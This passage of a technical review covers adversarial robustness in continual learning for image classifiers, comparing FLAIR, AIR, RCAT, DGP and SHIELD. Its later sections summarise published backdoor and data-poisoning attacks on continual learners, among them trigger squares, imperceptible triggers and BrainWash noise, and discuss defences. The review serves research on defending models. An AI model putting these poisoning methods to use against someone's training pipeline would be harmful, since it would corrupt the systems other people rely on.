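Distilling on attacked photos instead of clean ones makes only a modest difference. The variant with separate scores and distillation is close to LwF-MC, which distils on clean photos. Both score 40.24 percent on clean images, while accuracy under AutoAttack is 15.84 percent when distilling on attacked photos and 14.77 percent when distilling on clean ones.

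The difference term does surprisingly well alone. Lowering the aeroplane score by the same amount on every photo wouldn't change $\Delta f$, so the term shouldn't prevent the general fall in old scores that plain adversarial training causes. The experiment with only this term may also have used separate scores, which would prevent most of that fall. But the augmentation result is so close to that of plain adversarial training that the augmentation experiment must have used the ordinary loss over all classes. If the difference-term experiment did too, the term does more than the Taylor argument explains.

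Separate scores and distillation add 0.8 points under AutoAttack when the difference term and augmentation are already used. Four runs of FLAIR+ differed by about 0.4 points, so this gain is probably real but small.

### The teacher answers questions about the wrong photos

Without a buffer, FLAIR queries the teacher only on photos from the new task. It therefore preserves the teacher's aeroplane score on photos of deer and dogs, but not on photos of aeroplanes. This protects the aeroplane class only if the same features and weights determine the score on both kinds of photo.

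Some evidence suggests that the protection carries over to old tasks. The difference term reduced gradient and Hessian forgetting on the old tasks' test photos, although the trainer applied it only to new photos. In Cho and colleagues' plot for the first CIFAR-100 task, FLAIR also kept some accuracy, as EWC did.

The house numbers may suit this indirect approach unusually well. Digits share many strokes, and some photos show more than one digit. A photo labelled 8 may have a 1 from an earlier task at its edge, so the teacher's outputs can contain information about the 1. A photo of a ship is less likely to include a bird from an earlier task.

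Even with a good choice of photos, the student can only copy the teacher, including its mistakes. The teacher for the fifth task was the student for the fourth, so errors can accumulate. Kim and Lee found on MNIST digits that attacks transferred better between stages with more similar networks. Copying the old network closely could therefore help an attacker who has an earlier version, although FLAIR still did better in their tests than undefended networks.

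The choice of which version of the old network becomes the teacher also matters. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) showed that a network from the epoch with the best robust test accuracy reduced overfitting in its student, while a network from the end of training, which had already overfitted, increased it.

Lee and Chung's explanation focuses on photos that a student can't learn to classify robustly. All 60 ResNet-18s, trained in different ways, misclassified the same 5,217 CIFAR-10 training photos. In a simplified two-layer network, they proved that the student memorises noise in such photos if the teacher is confident about them, but not if it is uncertain. They recommend choosing a teacher by its uncertainty on these photos.

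Their experiments don't involve a sequence of tasks, and FLAIR's teacher mostly provides outputs for classes that don't appear in the new photos. The concern applies more directly to stored photos, which the teacher has already trained on many times. Saving the model from each task's best epoch, as measured on held-out photos, would be an easy precaution.

### AIR and sequences of attacks

Zhou and Hua (2024), in *Defense without Forgetting*, used a teacher for a different problem, in which the network trains on the same photos and classes throughout but the kind of attack changes, for example from PGD to FGSM. Their method, AIR (anisotropic and isotropic replay), is meant to preserve resistance to the earlier attack without storing anything.

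AIR queries the teacher on altered versions of the current attacked photos. Isotropic replay adds random noise to a photo, then randomly rotates, crops, flips or partly erases it. Anisotropic replay blends two attacked photos, with weights between 0.3 and 0.7. The student learns to match the teacher's outputs on both:

$$L_{\text{AIR}} = L_{\text{AT}} + \lambda_{\text{SD}}\,(L_{\text{IR}} + L_{\text{AR}}) + \lambda_{\text{reg}}\,L_{\text{reg}}$$

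$L_{\text{AT}}$ is the adversarial training loss for the new attack, and $L_{\text{IR}}$ and $L_{\text{AR}}$ are the two distillation losses. $L_{\text{reg}}$ brings the student's outputs on an attacked photo and its altered version closer together. Zhou and Hua alter the photos partly because the true label and the teacher's output could conflict as targets for exactly the same photo. FLAIR deals with a similar conflict by separating the classes, which isn't possible when the classes never change.

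On CIFAR-10, a network trained against PGD and then FGSM ended with 17.14 percent accuracy under PGD and 60.24 percent under FGSM. With AIR, the figures were 43.00 and 52.26 percent. Joint training against both attacks, the usual upper reference point, gave slightly lower figures of 42.56 and 49.81 percent.

FGSM training is known to leave networks vulnerable to PGD, so this order of attacks makes the benefit look larger than it would generally be. Zhou and Hua also didn't test against AutoAttack. *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* argues that AIR's augmentations may fail when the kinds of attack differ widely.

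AIR has a big advantage over FLAIR because aeroplanes are still in the training data at every stage. The trainer can query the teacher on photos very similar to the ones it should protect, and no new class competes with the old ones. Zhou and Hua compare their problem to domain-incremental learning. In the task-incremental setting, *SHIELD* uses AIR as a baseline and reports better results.

Dai and colleagues also studied sequences of attacks, but their regularisation term needs no teacher. They proved that the gap between a network's losses under two attacks is at most a constant times the average distance that the attacks can move its logits, plus a term that shrinks with more data. They therefore penalise

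$$\max_{x' \in C(x)} \|h(x') - h(x)\|_2$$

where $h$ gives the logits and $C(x)$ contains the permitted changes to $x$. FLAIR copies the teacher's shift in outputs under attack, while this penalty shrinks the shift directly. In one set of tests, the penalty raised the share of photos that withstood every attack in the sequence by 5.48 points. The proof compares attacks on the same data, so it doesn't guarantee anything about photos from an earlier task.

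### Protecting individual photos during a model update

An average can also hide losses when a developer replaces a robust model with a better one. In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues counted robustness negative flips. These are photos for which an attack, run separately against each model, finds an adversarial example against the new model but not the old one.

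They compared seven published robust models for CIFAR-10. Even when the new model was more robust on average, roughly 2 to 6 percent of test photos lost their robustness. In one update, robust error fell by 0.9 points, from 41.55 to 40.65 percent, but 6.3 percent of photos lost their robustness, so 7.2 percent must have gained it.

Robustness-congruent adversarial training (RCAT) fine-tunes the new model with two teachers:

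$$\gamma\,L\big(y, f(x')\big) + \alpha\,L_D\big(f(x'), f^{\text{src}}(x')\big) + \beta\,\mathbb{1}\big[\hat{y}^{\text{old}}(x') = y\big]\,L_D\big(f(x'), f^{\text{old}}(x')\big)$$

Here $x'$ is the attacked photo, $f^{\text{src}}$ is the new model before fine-tuning and $L_D$ is half the squared distance between two sets of logits. The three weights add up to 1. The bracket equals 1 if the old model classifies the attacked photo correctly and 0 otherwise, so RCAT avoids copying the old model's mistakes.

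RCAT's measured benefit is small. Compared with replacing the old model with the new one, it reduced robustness negative flips by an average of 0.18 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.66 points on ImageNet. Angioni and colleagues estimate a standard deviation of about 0.5 points for each flip rate, so the CIFAR-10 result could be due to chance. Distillation that ignored attacks increased these flips by 11 points on CIFAR-10.

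Angioni and colleagues stress that this isn't continual learning. The classes and the data stay the same, the developer can train on photos of every class, and the new model may have a different architecture. They expect the method to also work when the data change, but they haven't tested this.

RCAT's selective copying would be easy to add to FLAIR for stored photos, because the teacher can already predict their true labels. It wouldn't work for photos of new classes, for which the teacher can't provide a correct answer to copy. The flip count would also be useful for a sequence of tasks, since robust accuracy on aeroplanes could stay at 30 percent even if attacks now fool the network on many of the photos it used to classify correctly under attack.

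## Restricting weight changes to keep old input gradients stable

FLAIR trains the new network to keep the old one's input gradients, but without a buffer it can compare the two networks only on photos from the new task. Double Gradient Projection (DGP), which Ru and colleagues proposed in 2024, instead blocks weight changes that would alter the network's outputs or input gradients on old photos, without storing any of those photos.

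### Weight changes that leave old outputs alone

DGP extends gradient projection memory (GPM), a method for reducing ordinary forgetting. *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (Saha, Garg and Roy, 2021) starts from the fact that each layer multiplies its input $h$ by its weights $W$, so a weight change $\Delta W$ changes the result by $\Delta W h$. If $\Delta W h$ is zero for every old input in every layer, the network's answers on the old task can't change.

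Suppose a neuron has two inputs and weights (1, 0). An old photo has the input values (1, 1), so the output is 1. Training on a new photo with the values (1, 0) would add (2, 0) to the weights, which would raise the output on the old photo from 1 to 3.

GPM splits the change (2, 0) into two parts, (1, 1) along the old input and (1, −1) at a right angle to it, and applies only the second. The weights become (2, −1), and the output on the old photo is still 2 − 1 = 1. The output on the new photo rises from 1 to 2 instead of to 3, so the network still learns, but more slowly.

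Real tasks have thousands of inputs, which together usually extend at least slightly in every direction. Blocking all of those directions would stop learning altogether. GPM therefore uses singular value decomposition (SVD), which ranks directions by their share of the inputs' total squared size, and stores only enough of them to reach a threshold such as 95 or 99 percent. With the stored directions as the columns of a matrix $M$, each update becomes

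$$\nabla_W L \;\leftarrow\; \nabla_W L - (\nabla_W L)\,M M^T$$

*Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2019) describes an earlier method, which stores the directions in which weight changes would alter the network's outputs on old tasks. Each direction contains one number for every weight in the network. On images of digits with scrambled pixels, GPM needed about 1/400 as much memory as this method.

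### Why the slope needs its own protection

In the example, GPM preserved the neuron's answer but made the neuron easier to attack. An attacker who can change each input by up to 0.1 can lower the output by at most 0.1 when the weights are (1, 0), but by up to 0.3 when they are (2, −1). This is one way projection could make a network more vulnerable, as Ru and colleagues observed.

DGP adds a second constraint. If $x$ is an old photo and $h^l(x)$ is the input it produces at layer $l$, a weight change should satisfy both

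$$\Delta W^l\, h^l(x) = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta W^l\, \frac{\partial h^l(x)}{\partial x} = 0$$

If both constraints hold in every layer, the outputs on old photos and the gradients of those outputs with respect to the pixels stay the same. The second constraint relies on the first because a unit in the usual ReLU network passes on a gradient only while it is active, and the first constraint keeps the same units active.

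If the old input gradients stay stable, a small attack should have about the same effect after later training as before. A larger attack can switch units on or off, which changes the gradient between the clean input and the attacked one. The constraint also preserves large gradients, so the network needs a defence that makes them small in the first place.

In most of their experiments, Ru and colleagues use input gradient regularisation for this, not adversarial training. It never shows the network an attacked photo. Instead, it penalises the slope of the classification loss:

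$$L = \text{CE}\big(f(x), y\big) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_x \text{CE}\big(f(x), y\big)\big\|$$

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, found that networks trained with a penalty on input gradients resisted adversarial examples made for other networks. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), the penalty almost doubles the computation needed for training. Ten-step PGD increases it elevenfold.

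The first layer is a problem for DGP. Its input is the photo itself, so the slope stays the same only if the weights don't change, as in the single-neuron example. Ru and colleagues found that freezing this layer after the first task seriously impaired later learning, so they gave each task its own first layer.

### The algorithm

For each task, the trainer does the following:

1. Train with the gradient penalty. From the second task on, remove the part of each layer's update that lies along stored directions.
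2. Run a sample of the task's photos through the trained network and collect the inputs to each layer. Remove whatever the stored directions already cover, run SVD on the rest and store the main new directions.
3. Do the same with the gradients of those inputs with respect to the pixels.
4. Discard the photos and move on.

The samples contain 300 digits or 100 colour photos. Convolutional layers apply the same weights to every patch of an image, so in these layers the directions describe patches instead of whole inputs.

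DGP keeps one pool of directions for all tasks, and a layer with 256 inputs can never have more than 256 of them. This limits how much storage can grow, although *SHIELD* criticises DGP for storing large amounts of gradient information for each task. Storage for the separate first layers does grow with the number of tasks.

### Preserving only a sum

The gradients in step 3 take up a lot of space because each of the 300 digits has 784 pixels and each pixel has its own row of gradients, which makes 235,200 rows per layer. Ru and colleagues add up the rows for each digit, which leaves only 300 rows for SVD.

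This shortcut weakens the guarantee considerably. The sum of an output's gradients over all pixels describes only how the output changes if every pixel gets brighter by the same amount, but an attacker brightens some pixels and darkens others. In the example, the old weights (1, 0) and the new weights (2, −1) both add up to 1, so the shortcut would allow the change that tripled the attacker's influence.

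Ru and colleagues report that the shortcut worked well enough in practice. One possible reason is that each photo contributes a different direction, so a few hundred photos may cover most of the directions in a layer. In that case, DGP may preserve input gradients partly by letting the network change less overall. On the digits and CIFAR-100, GPM and DGP used the same threshold for layer inputs, but DGP also blocked further directions. Running GPM with a higher threshold would show whether it matters that those extra directions come from gradients.

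They also checked the gradients directly. On photos from the first task, the gradients stayed more similar to the original ones with DGP than with the other methods. But they measured this with cosine similarity, which ignores size. For example, (1, 0) and (2, −1) have a high cosine similarity of 0.89, even though the second vector is more than twice as long as the first.

### Results on digits

Permuted MNIST scrambles the pixels of the digits in a different way for each task. Like rotated MNIST and split CIFAR-100, it has ten tasks here. These are final averages in percent, all with input gradient regularisation:

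| Method | Permuted, clean | Permuted, PGD | Permuted, AutoAttack | Rotated, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, PGD | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 36.8 | 15.4 | 14.1 | 14.1 | 12.8 | 10.3 |
| EWC | 84.9 | 43.1 | 39.4 | 45.1 | 23.2 | 12.6 |
| GEM (replay-based constraint) | 96.4 | 75.5 | 12.1 | 11.9 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| GPM | 97.2 | 72.9 | 70.4 | 68.8 | 36.6 | 34.4 |
| DGP | 97.6 | 81.2 | 81.6 | 81.6 | 39.2 | 36.6 |

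The AutoAttack columns are more reliable than the PGD columns. GEM looks robust on permuted digits under PGD but falls to 12.1 percent under AutoAttack, so PGD must have missed most of the adversarial examples. The budgets also differ between the columns.

DGP preserves robustness on permuted MNIST. Final accuracy and backward transfer together imply that newly learned tasks averaged about 80 percent accuracy under AutoAttack with GPM and about 82 percent with DGP. Later training lowered this accuracy on earlier tasks by 11 points with GPM but only 1 point with DGP. DGP's lower forgetting is therefore not a result of tasks starting out less robust, as FLAIR's partly was.

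The separate first layers make these benchmarks much easier. A new first layer can undo the scrambling and pass the shared layers the same features as before, so they hardly need to change. In this small network, the ten first layers contain about 97 percent of the weights. The set-up also requires the task label at test time, which permuted MNIST normally doesn't provide. The baselines had separate first layers too, so the comparison is fair, but it provides little evidence about networks that share most of their weights.

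Some of the baselines are suspiciously weak. Orthogonal gradient descent with the gradient penalty reached 46.8 percent clean accuracy on permuted MNIST, while Saha and colleagues got 82.56 percent without the penalty, on a smaller network. Ru and colleagues suspect that defences and continual learning methods interfere with each other, but poor tuning could also explain the low accuracy.

They also tried adversarial training in place of the gradient penalty, but only with FGSM examples on permuted MNIST, and they show the results only as curves. Since FGSM training can leave a network vulnerable to PGD attacks, these results are weak evidence about whether DGP would preserve the robustness from PGD training.

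### Results on colour photos

CIFAR-100 is a better test because its ten tasks share about 96 percent of the weights, though each has its own first layer and classifier. DGP's advantage over GPM shrinks to 2.2 points under AutoAttack, and earlier tasks lose about as much robustness with either method (12 and 13 points). Under PGD, earlier tasks lose 9 points with DGP and 17 with GPM, but DGP's tasks are also about 5 points less robust when first learned.

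The effect on clean accuracy is unclear. As printed, the CIFAR-100 table gives the unprotected network 19.4 percent on clean photos and 46.5 percent under FGSM, which would mean the attack more than doubled its accuracy. The two headings are probably reversed, and *SHIELD* reprints the figures with the columns swapped. With that correction, however, DGP beats GPM on clean photos by 9 points, while Ru and colleagues describe it as slightly worse.

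For split miniImageNet, which has ten tasks of five classes, Ru and colleagues report their results only as curves. *SHIELD* lists accuracies under AutoAttack of 32.1 percent for DGP and 26.3 percent for GPM, and attributes them to Ru and colleagues. It's unclear where these figures come from, because *SHIELD* also lists backward transfer, which Ru and colleagues say they didn't calculate for this dataset. Guessing would score 20 percent, so if the figures are right, DGP is only 12 points better than chance.

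The attacks were also mild. AutoAttack's budget was 2/255 on the colour photos, a quarter of the usual 8/255, and 20/255 on the digits, less than a third of the 0.25 that Goodfellow and colleagues used. Ru and colleagues explain that with the usual budgets, robustness fell sharply after two or three new tasks with every method they used, including DGP. DGP's advantage appeared only when they weakened the attacks.

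### Running out of room

Each new task adds stored directions, which leaves fewer for later tasks. When Saha and colleagues trained GPM on five quite different datasets, it had blocked 78 percent of the available directions by the end. Once it has blocked all of them, the shared layers can't learn anything more.

Learning can also stall when a new task resembles an old one. The update for a photo always points along that photo's own input, so a new photo with the values (2, 2) would teach the example neuron nothing, because its whole update lies along the old input (1, 1). *TRGP* (2022) describes the general case, where a new task's inputs lie entirely within the old directions and the projected update is zero. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) notes that such methods struggle or break down when tasks' inputs overlap substantially, and that later work has therefore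 relaxed the constraint.

DGP fills its pool of stored directions faster than GPM because it stores two sets of them. When the pool is full, the trainer can compress it by running another SVD and dropping the least important directions, which reduces protection for old tasks.

Ru and colleagues also say that DGP takes twice the memory and computing time of GPM because it runs SVD twice per task. The extra time is probably modest. In Saha and colleagues' experiments, SVD took 0.2 to 6 percent of GPM's training time on three benchmarks, and 30 percent on miniImageNet, where the model trained on each task for only ten epochs.

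A later projection method might leave the network more room to learn. Peng and colleagues added a second projection to counter adversarial alignment, and it raised clean accuracy by 12.7 percent on average when combined with techniques that help the network keep learning. A natural next step would be to combine this projection with DGP's gradient constraint.

### Certified robustness

An attack can show that a network is vulnerable, but not that it is safe. Certified training aims to prove safety. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) explains that adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, since a stronger attack might exist. Certified training typically minimises an upper bound.

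Interval bound propagation gets this bound by sending a whole box of permitted inputs through the network. If a box has midpoint $\mu$ and radius $r$, a layer with weights $W$ and constant terms $b$ turns it into a box with

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

For the neuron with weights (2, −1), an input of (1, 1) with radius 0.1 gives an output between 0.7 and 1.3. A photo is certified if the lowest possible score of the right class is above the highest possible score of every other class. The boxes become too large as they pass through more layers, so a network can be robust on a photo that isn't certified.

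*SHIELD* (2025) applies this to a sequence of tasks. It trains a hypernetwork instead of projecting updates. The hypernetwork generates a full set of classifier weights for each task from a short vector. While it learns a new task, a penalty discourages changes to the weights it generates for old tasks. The main experiments are task-incremental.

According to a theorem in the paper, an old certificate remains valid if no logit changes by more than half the certified margin. This margin is the gap between the lowest logit of the right class and the highest logit of any other class.

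As stated, the theorem measures that change only on the unaltered photo, which isn't enough. When the example neuron's weights changed from (1, 0) to (2, −1), its output on the old photo stayed the same, but its lowest possible output fell from 0.9 to 0.7. If the other class has a fixed score of 0.8, the certificate is lost. The condition would have to limit the change over the whole box.

These are the results under AutoAttack, in percent, at the budgets that Ru and colleagues used:

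| Benchmark | DGP | SHIELD, similar size | SHIELD, main version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | 81.6 | 88.43 | 80.08 |
| Rotated MNIST | 81.6 | 90.36 | 82.91 |
| CIFAR-100 | 36.6 | 54.55 | 63.08 |
| miniImageNet | 32.1 | not given | 57.90 |

The main version also trains on blends of two boxes, with a smaller radius the further the blend is from both photos. The similar-sized version did better on digits, probably because it trained with a radius of 25/255, which is larger than the attack's budget, while the main version used 0.01, or about 2.6/255. This protection reduced clean accuracy, which was 93.12 percent on rotated digits, compared with 98.1 percent for DGP.

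SHIELD also forgets very little. On clean CIFAR-100 photos, it apparently lost less than half a percentage point of accuracy on earlier tasks, while DGP lost 13. One table in the paper lists their backward transfer as −0.41 and −0.13, but the units seem to differ. The paper elsewhere gives SHIELD a value of −8.39, which is impossible as a fraction, so SHIELD's figures must be in percentage points.

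The PGD comparison on digits is less convincing. SHIELD's main version scores 97.88 percent under PGD on rotated MNIST, almost the same as its clean accuracy of 98.32 percent, although a single FGSM step lowers it to 83.03 percent. The PGD attack was probably much weaker than the one Ru and colleagues used. Ru and colleagues don't explain the symbols for their PGD settings, and one group may have read as the step size what the other read as the budget.

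SHIELD keeps most of its lead over DGP on CIFAR-100 without certified training. Its hypernetwork scored 56.58 percent under AutoAttack without the interval loss, 20 points more than DGP, and adding the loss raised the score by 6.5 points. On Tiny ImageNet, split into 40 tasks of five classes, an ordinary hypernetwork scored 46.37 percent and SHIELD scored 51.78 percent. Undefended networks don't usually withstand attacks this well, so an attack budget of 2/255 may be too small to show much about how robust these models are.

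## Attacks through the training data of later tasks

So far the attacker has altered test photos. An attacker can also tamper with a later task's training data, such as the frog and horse photos, to damage the network's performance on aeroplanes.

### False memories

In 2020, Umer and colleagues planted a backdoor in networks trained with EWC. They put a small grey square in the corner of 1 percent of a later task's digits and gave those digits a false label, so the networks learned to associate the square with that label. An attacker can then make the networks misread digits from the first task by adding the square to them. The attacker needs access to some of a later task's training data and to the test images, but not to the model or the first task's training data.

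On permuted MNIST, they poisoned all four later tasks and put the square on half of the first task's test digits. Accuracy on that task was 68.6 percent, compared with 97.8 percent without an attack. Accuracy on the unmarked digits was 98.0 percent, so the network hadn't forgotten the task. Since half the digits were marked, it must have got about 39 percent of those right.

Poisoning only the last task had much less effect. The network still classified about 85 percent of the marked digits correctly, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that one poisoned task gives the attacker complete control. But on split MNIST, which has two digits per task, poisoning one task lowered accuracy on marked digits to about 54 percent, close to guessing.

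Umer and Polikar (2021), in *Adversarial Targeted Forgetting in Regularization and Generative Based Continual Learning Models*, used a trigger that changed pixel values by 3 percent of their range, too little for people to see. They again poisoned 1 percent of each later task's training data, falsely labeling the poisoned images "zero", and then added the trigger to all of the first task's test digits except the zeros. On rotated digits, accuracy on the first task fell from about 88 percent to about 10 percent with EWC and two similar methods. The real zeros account for nearly all of that 10 percent, so the backdoor worked almost every time.

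The result was similar for generative replay, in which a second network produces imitations of old digits for the classifier to train on. Accuracy fell from about 96 to 11 percent. But this attack also required real digits from the first task, because training on the imitations keeps reinforcing the correct labels.

### Poison that causes forgetting

A backdoor has no effect until the attacker uses the trigger, but other attacks lower accuracy on unaltered images from earlier tasks. In *Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2022) created new-task data that lowers accuracy on one chosen earlier task. They tested the attack on EWC and SI with variants of MNIST.

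*BrainWash* (Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues, 2023) attacks all earlier tasks at once. The attacker adds noise to the newest task's photos without changing the labels. To do this, the attacker needs a copy of the current model and the newest task's data. The attacker doesn't need the old data, because rough substitutes reconstructed from the model work about as well, and doesn't need to know which continual learning method the developer uses.

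They tested five methods that penalise weight changes, using a ResNet-18 with a separate output layer for each task. These are the results for EWC, as the average change in clean accuracy on earlier tasks, in points. The noise limits are on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Dataset | No attack | Random noise, 0.1 | Attack, 0.1 | Random noise, 0.3 | Attack, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | −5.2 | −5.1 | −12.6 | −12.2 | −29.1 |
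| miniImageNet, 10 tasks | −3.9 | −1.5 | −23.1 | −14.6 | −34.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 20 tasks | −0.4 | +0.7 | −7.1 | −7.3 | −25.9 |

The smaller limit, 0.1, is about three times the usual 8/255, and the larger, 0.3, is nearly ten times. At 0.3, random noise alone does a lot of damage. With one method, RWALK, earlier tasks on CIFAR-100 lost 25.5 points under random noise and only 21.6 under the attack. The results at 0.1 are more convincing because random noise did little damage there.

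The attack also lowers accuracy on the newest task, and this drop could reveal the attack. With EWC on CIFAR-100 and a limit of 0.1, accuracy fell from 68.3 to 51.0 percent. A "cautious" version, designed to preserve accuracy on the newest task, kept it at 58.8 percent and lowered accuracy on the earlier tasks by 9.5 points instead of 12.6.

Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) showed in *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* that an attacker can do harm without access to the model. The attacker controls one task, knows nothing about the others, and applies ordinary corruptions such as blur to correctly labelled photos. They tested LwF and EWC in the class-incremental setting.

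The more harmful version generally corrupts only half of a task's classes, so the network can tell corrupted classes from clean ones by the corruption instead of the content. With LwF, corrupting one of the two classes in the third of five CIFAR-10 tasks lowered final accuracy from 62.3 to 43.8 percent on earlier tasks and from 63.9 to 50.2 percent on later ones. Joint training on the same data left accuracy on the other tasks intact. The attack isn't subtle, though, since on CIFAR-100 corrupting 80 percent of the photos in the affected classes did much less damage than corrupting all of them.

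### Poison that hinders later learning

In *Catastrophic Learning*, Kluss and Bunzel (2026) describe their attacks as the first to target the learning of new tasks, although Pawlak and colleagues had already measured an attack's effect on such learning. Kluss and Bunzel trained networks on MNIST or CIFAR-10 one class at a time, using iCaRL, ER-ACE (another replay method) or DER. DER here adds a new feature extractor for each task and is unrelated to DER++.

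The attacker must have one task's training data and know a label from another task. For four of the six attacks, the attacker must also have the model, or a good copy of it, and know the learning method.

The simplest attack gives images of one class the label of a later class. This lowered accuracy on the later class by up to 62 points on MNIST with iCaRL, and by up to 40 points on CIFAR-10 with DER. Swapping the images instead of the labels lowered that accuracy by up to 60 points on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the swap hardly affected DER's learning of the later class, but it raised forgetting by up to about 25 points across the three methods.

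The other four attacks make smaller changes to the pixels. Two of them alter the photos of the task they are meant to block, and accuracy on that task fell to nearly zero. The other two alter an earlier task and leave the target's data clean, which would be much harder for a developer to notice. With these two, accuracy on the target fell in some cases and rose in others, once by more than 20 points. So there's little evidence that small pixel changes in one task can reliably block a later, clean one.

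Even these changes were fairly large. Kluss and Bunzel allowed a distance of up to 6, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing every value in a CIFAR-10 photo by 8/255 gives a distance of only 1.7.

### False labels and triggers

Adversarial training can't correct a false label and, as noted earlier, it spreads that label to all the similar photos around the original.

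Whether adversarial training removes a backdoor should depend on the trigger. If a poisoned photo of a frog is labelled "horse" and its trigger is faint enough to fit within the perturbation budget, PGD can erase the trigger during training, which leaves a plain frog with the wrong label. PGD can also add the trigger to correctly labelled frogs. This makes the trigger a poor predictor of the label, so the network should be less likely to rely on it. A grey square changes a few pixels by far more than 8/255, so PGD can't erase it.

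The results of Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, roughly fit this explanation. They trained a ResNet-18 on poisoned CIFAR-10 photos. When the trigger was a small checkerboard patch, the attack still succeeded 100 percent of the time after adversarial training at 12/255, although clean accuracy had fallen to about 80 percent. Success dropped to nearly zero only at 16/255, where clean accuracy was about 70 percent. When the trigger was a faint picture blended over the whole photo, training at 4/255 cut the success rate from 98.47 to 4.56 percent.

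In earlier work, Weng and colleagues found that adversarial training can make a backdoor stronger. Gao and colleagues saw the same pattern with small patches at perturbation budgets up to 12/255. Perhaps the network relies more on the patch because PGD makes other features less dependable.

A different kind of adversarial training worked much better against patches. It distorts the patch by moving pixels instead of changing their values, and it cut the success rate to 3.03 percent with 84.21 percent clean accuracy. Combining both kinds lowered the average success rate over seven triggers from 97.24 to 2.44 percent, but clean accuracy fell from 94.41 to 81.60 percent. Most of those attacks used false labels, so adversarial training can help against mislabelled data if the false label depends on a trigger that the training can disrupt.

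By this reasoning, the usual adversarial training would probably not protect against the grey square that Umer and colleagues used. It might protect against Umer and Polikar's faint trigger, since a change of 0.03 is just below 8/255. But the network would learn to ignore that trigger on the later tasks' digits, which would protect the first task only if the network also ignored the trigger on the first task's digits.

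*What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) adapts adversarial training to this threat by creating poisoned examples during training instead of ordinary adversarial ones. It reports that this method defends better than ordinary adversarial training against both backdoors and poison aimed at a single test image, and reduces performance less.

### Small changes to correctly labelled photos

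Adversarial training has a much better case against small changes to photos with correct labels. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, proved that the loss on the original data $D$ can't exceed the adversarial loss on the poisoned data $\hat{D}$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(f(x), y)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{(\hat{x},y)\sim \hat{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f(\hat{x}+\delta), y\big)\Big]$$

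If the attacker moved a photo by at most $\epsilon$, the original is still within $\epsilon$ of the altered version, so the worst case around the altered photo is at least as bad as the original. This argument requires correct labels and a perturbation budget in training at least as large as the attacker's.

In tests of six kinds of poison on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, ordinary training reached 9 to 61 percent clean accuracy, and adversarial training reached 83 to 87 percent. Adversarial training on clean data reached 85.18 percent, so adversarial training on the poisoned data undid nearly all of the damage.

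But ordinary training on clean data reached 94.62 percent, so a developer who uses adversarial training loses those 9 points of accuracy whether or not anyone attacks. The loss can be far larger on harder images. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) reports that adversarial training lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.13 to 47.91 percent.

Later attacks weakened the case for adversarial training as a defense against poisoning. *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (2021) describes poison designed to defeat adversarial training, including TRADES and MART. Wen, Zhao and colleagues showed that poison can lower clean accuracy even when the perturbation budget used in training is at least as large as the poison's (*Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?*, 2023). This is consistent with the proof, which establishes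 only that the clean loss is no higher than the adversarial loss on the poisoned data. If the poison keeps the adversarial loss high, the clean loss can be high too.

Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, found a problem that is easier to miss. They made each training photo slightly easier to recognise by strengthening features that predict the class but break under attack. Adversarially trained networks then relied on those features. These are the results for CIFAR-10, in percent:

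| Training photos | Training budget | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 8/255 | 82.17 | 46.99 |
| Poisoned | 8/255 | 88.07 | 35.44 |
| Poisoned | 14/255 | 80.00 | 48.63 |

Clean accuracy rose by 6 points, so a developer who checked only that would think the data were unusually good. A larger training budget restored the robustness. If the attacker's budget is $\epsilon$, a training budget of $2\epsilon$ is always enough in theory, because the region of radius $2\epsilon$ around the altered photo contains the region of radius $\epsilon$ around the original.

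The attack worked best when it poisoned the entire training set. When 80 percent of the photos were clean, robust accuracy under PGD was 50.56 percent, about the same as with no poison. This result is less reassuring for continual learning, because one supplier may provide all the data for a task.

### No test in continual learning

The 2021 proof doesn't cover old tasks. If the frogs and horses are poisoned, it limits the network's loss on clean frogs and horses, but not on aeroplanes from an earlier task. Tao and colleagues also note that an attacker might exploit the order of the data if training is sequential, and leave this to future work. Even if the proof did cover old tasks, the usual training budget would be too small against *BrainWash*.

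Adversarial training might still weaken such an attack, because the attacker designs the noise for its effect on the weight updates and PGD then changes the photos again. But Mi and colleagues found that adversarial training with a buffer increases forgetting even on clean data, so it could also add to the damage.

No one seems to have directly tested adversarial training against poisoning in continual learning. Pawlak and colleagues wrote in 2025 that some robust training methods could be adapted to this setting but that nobody had evaluated them in it. A fair test would need four networks, one for each combination of training method (ordinary or adversarial) and new task (clean or poisoned). Researchers would then compare how much extra forgetting the poison causes under each training method. Comparing only the two poisoned networks would not separate the forgetting caused by the poison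 from the forgetting that adversarial training causes by itself.

### Checking the data and the update

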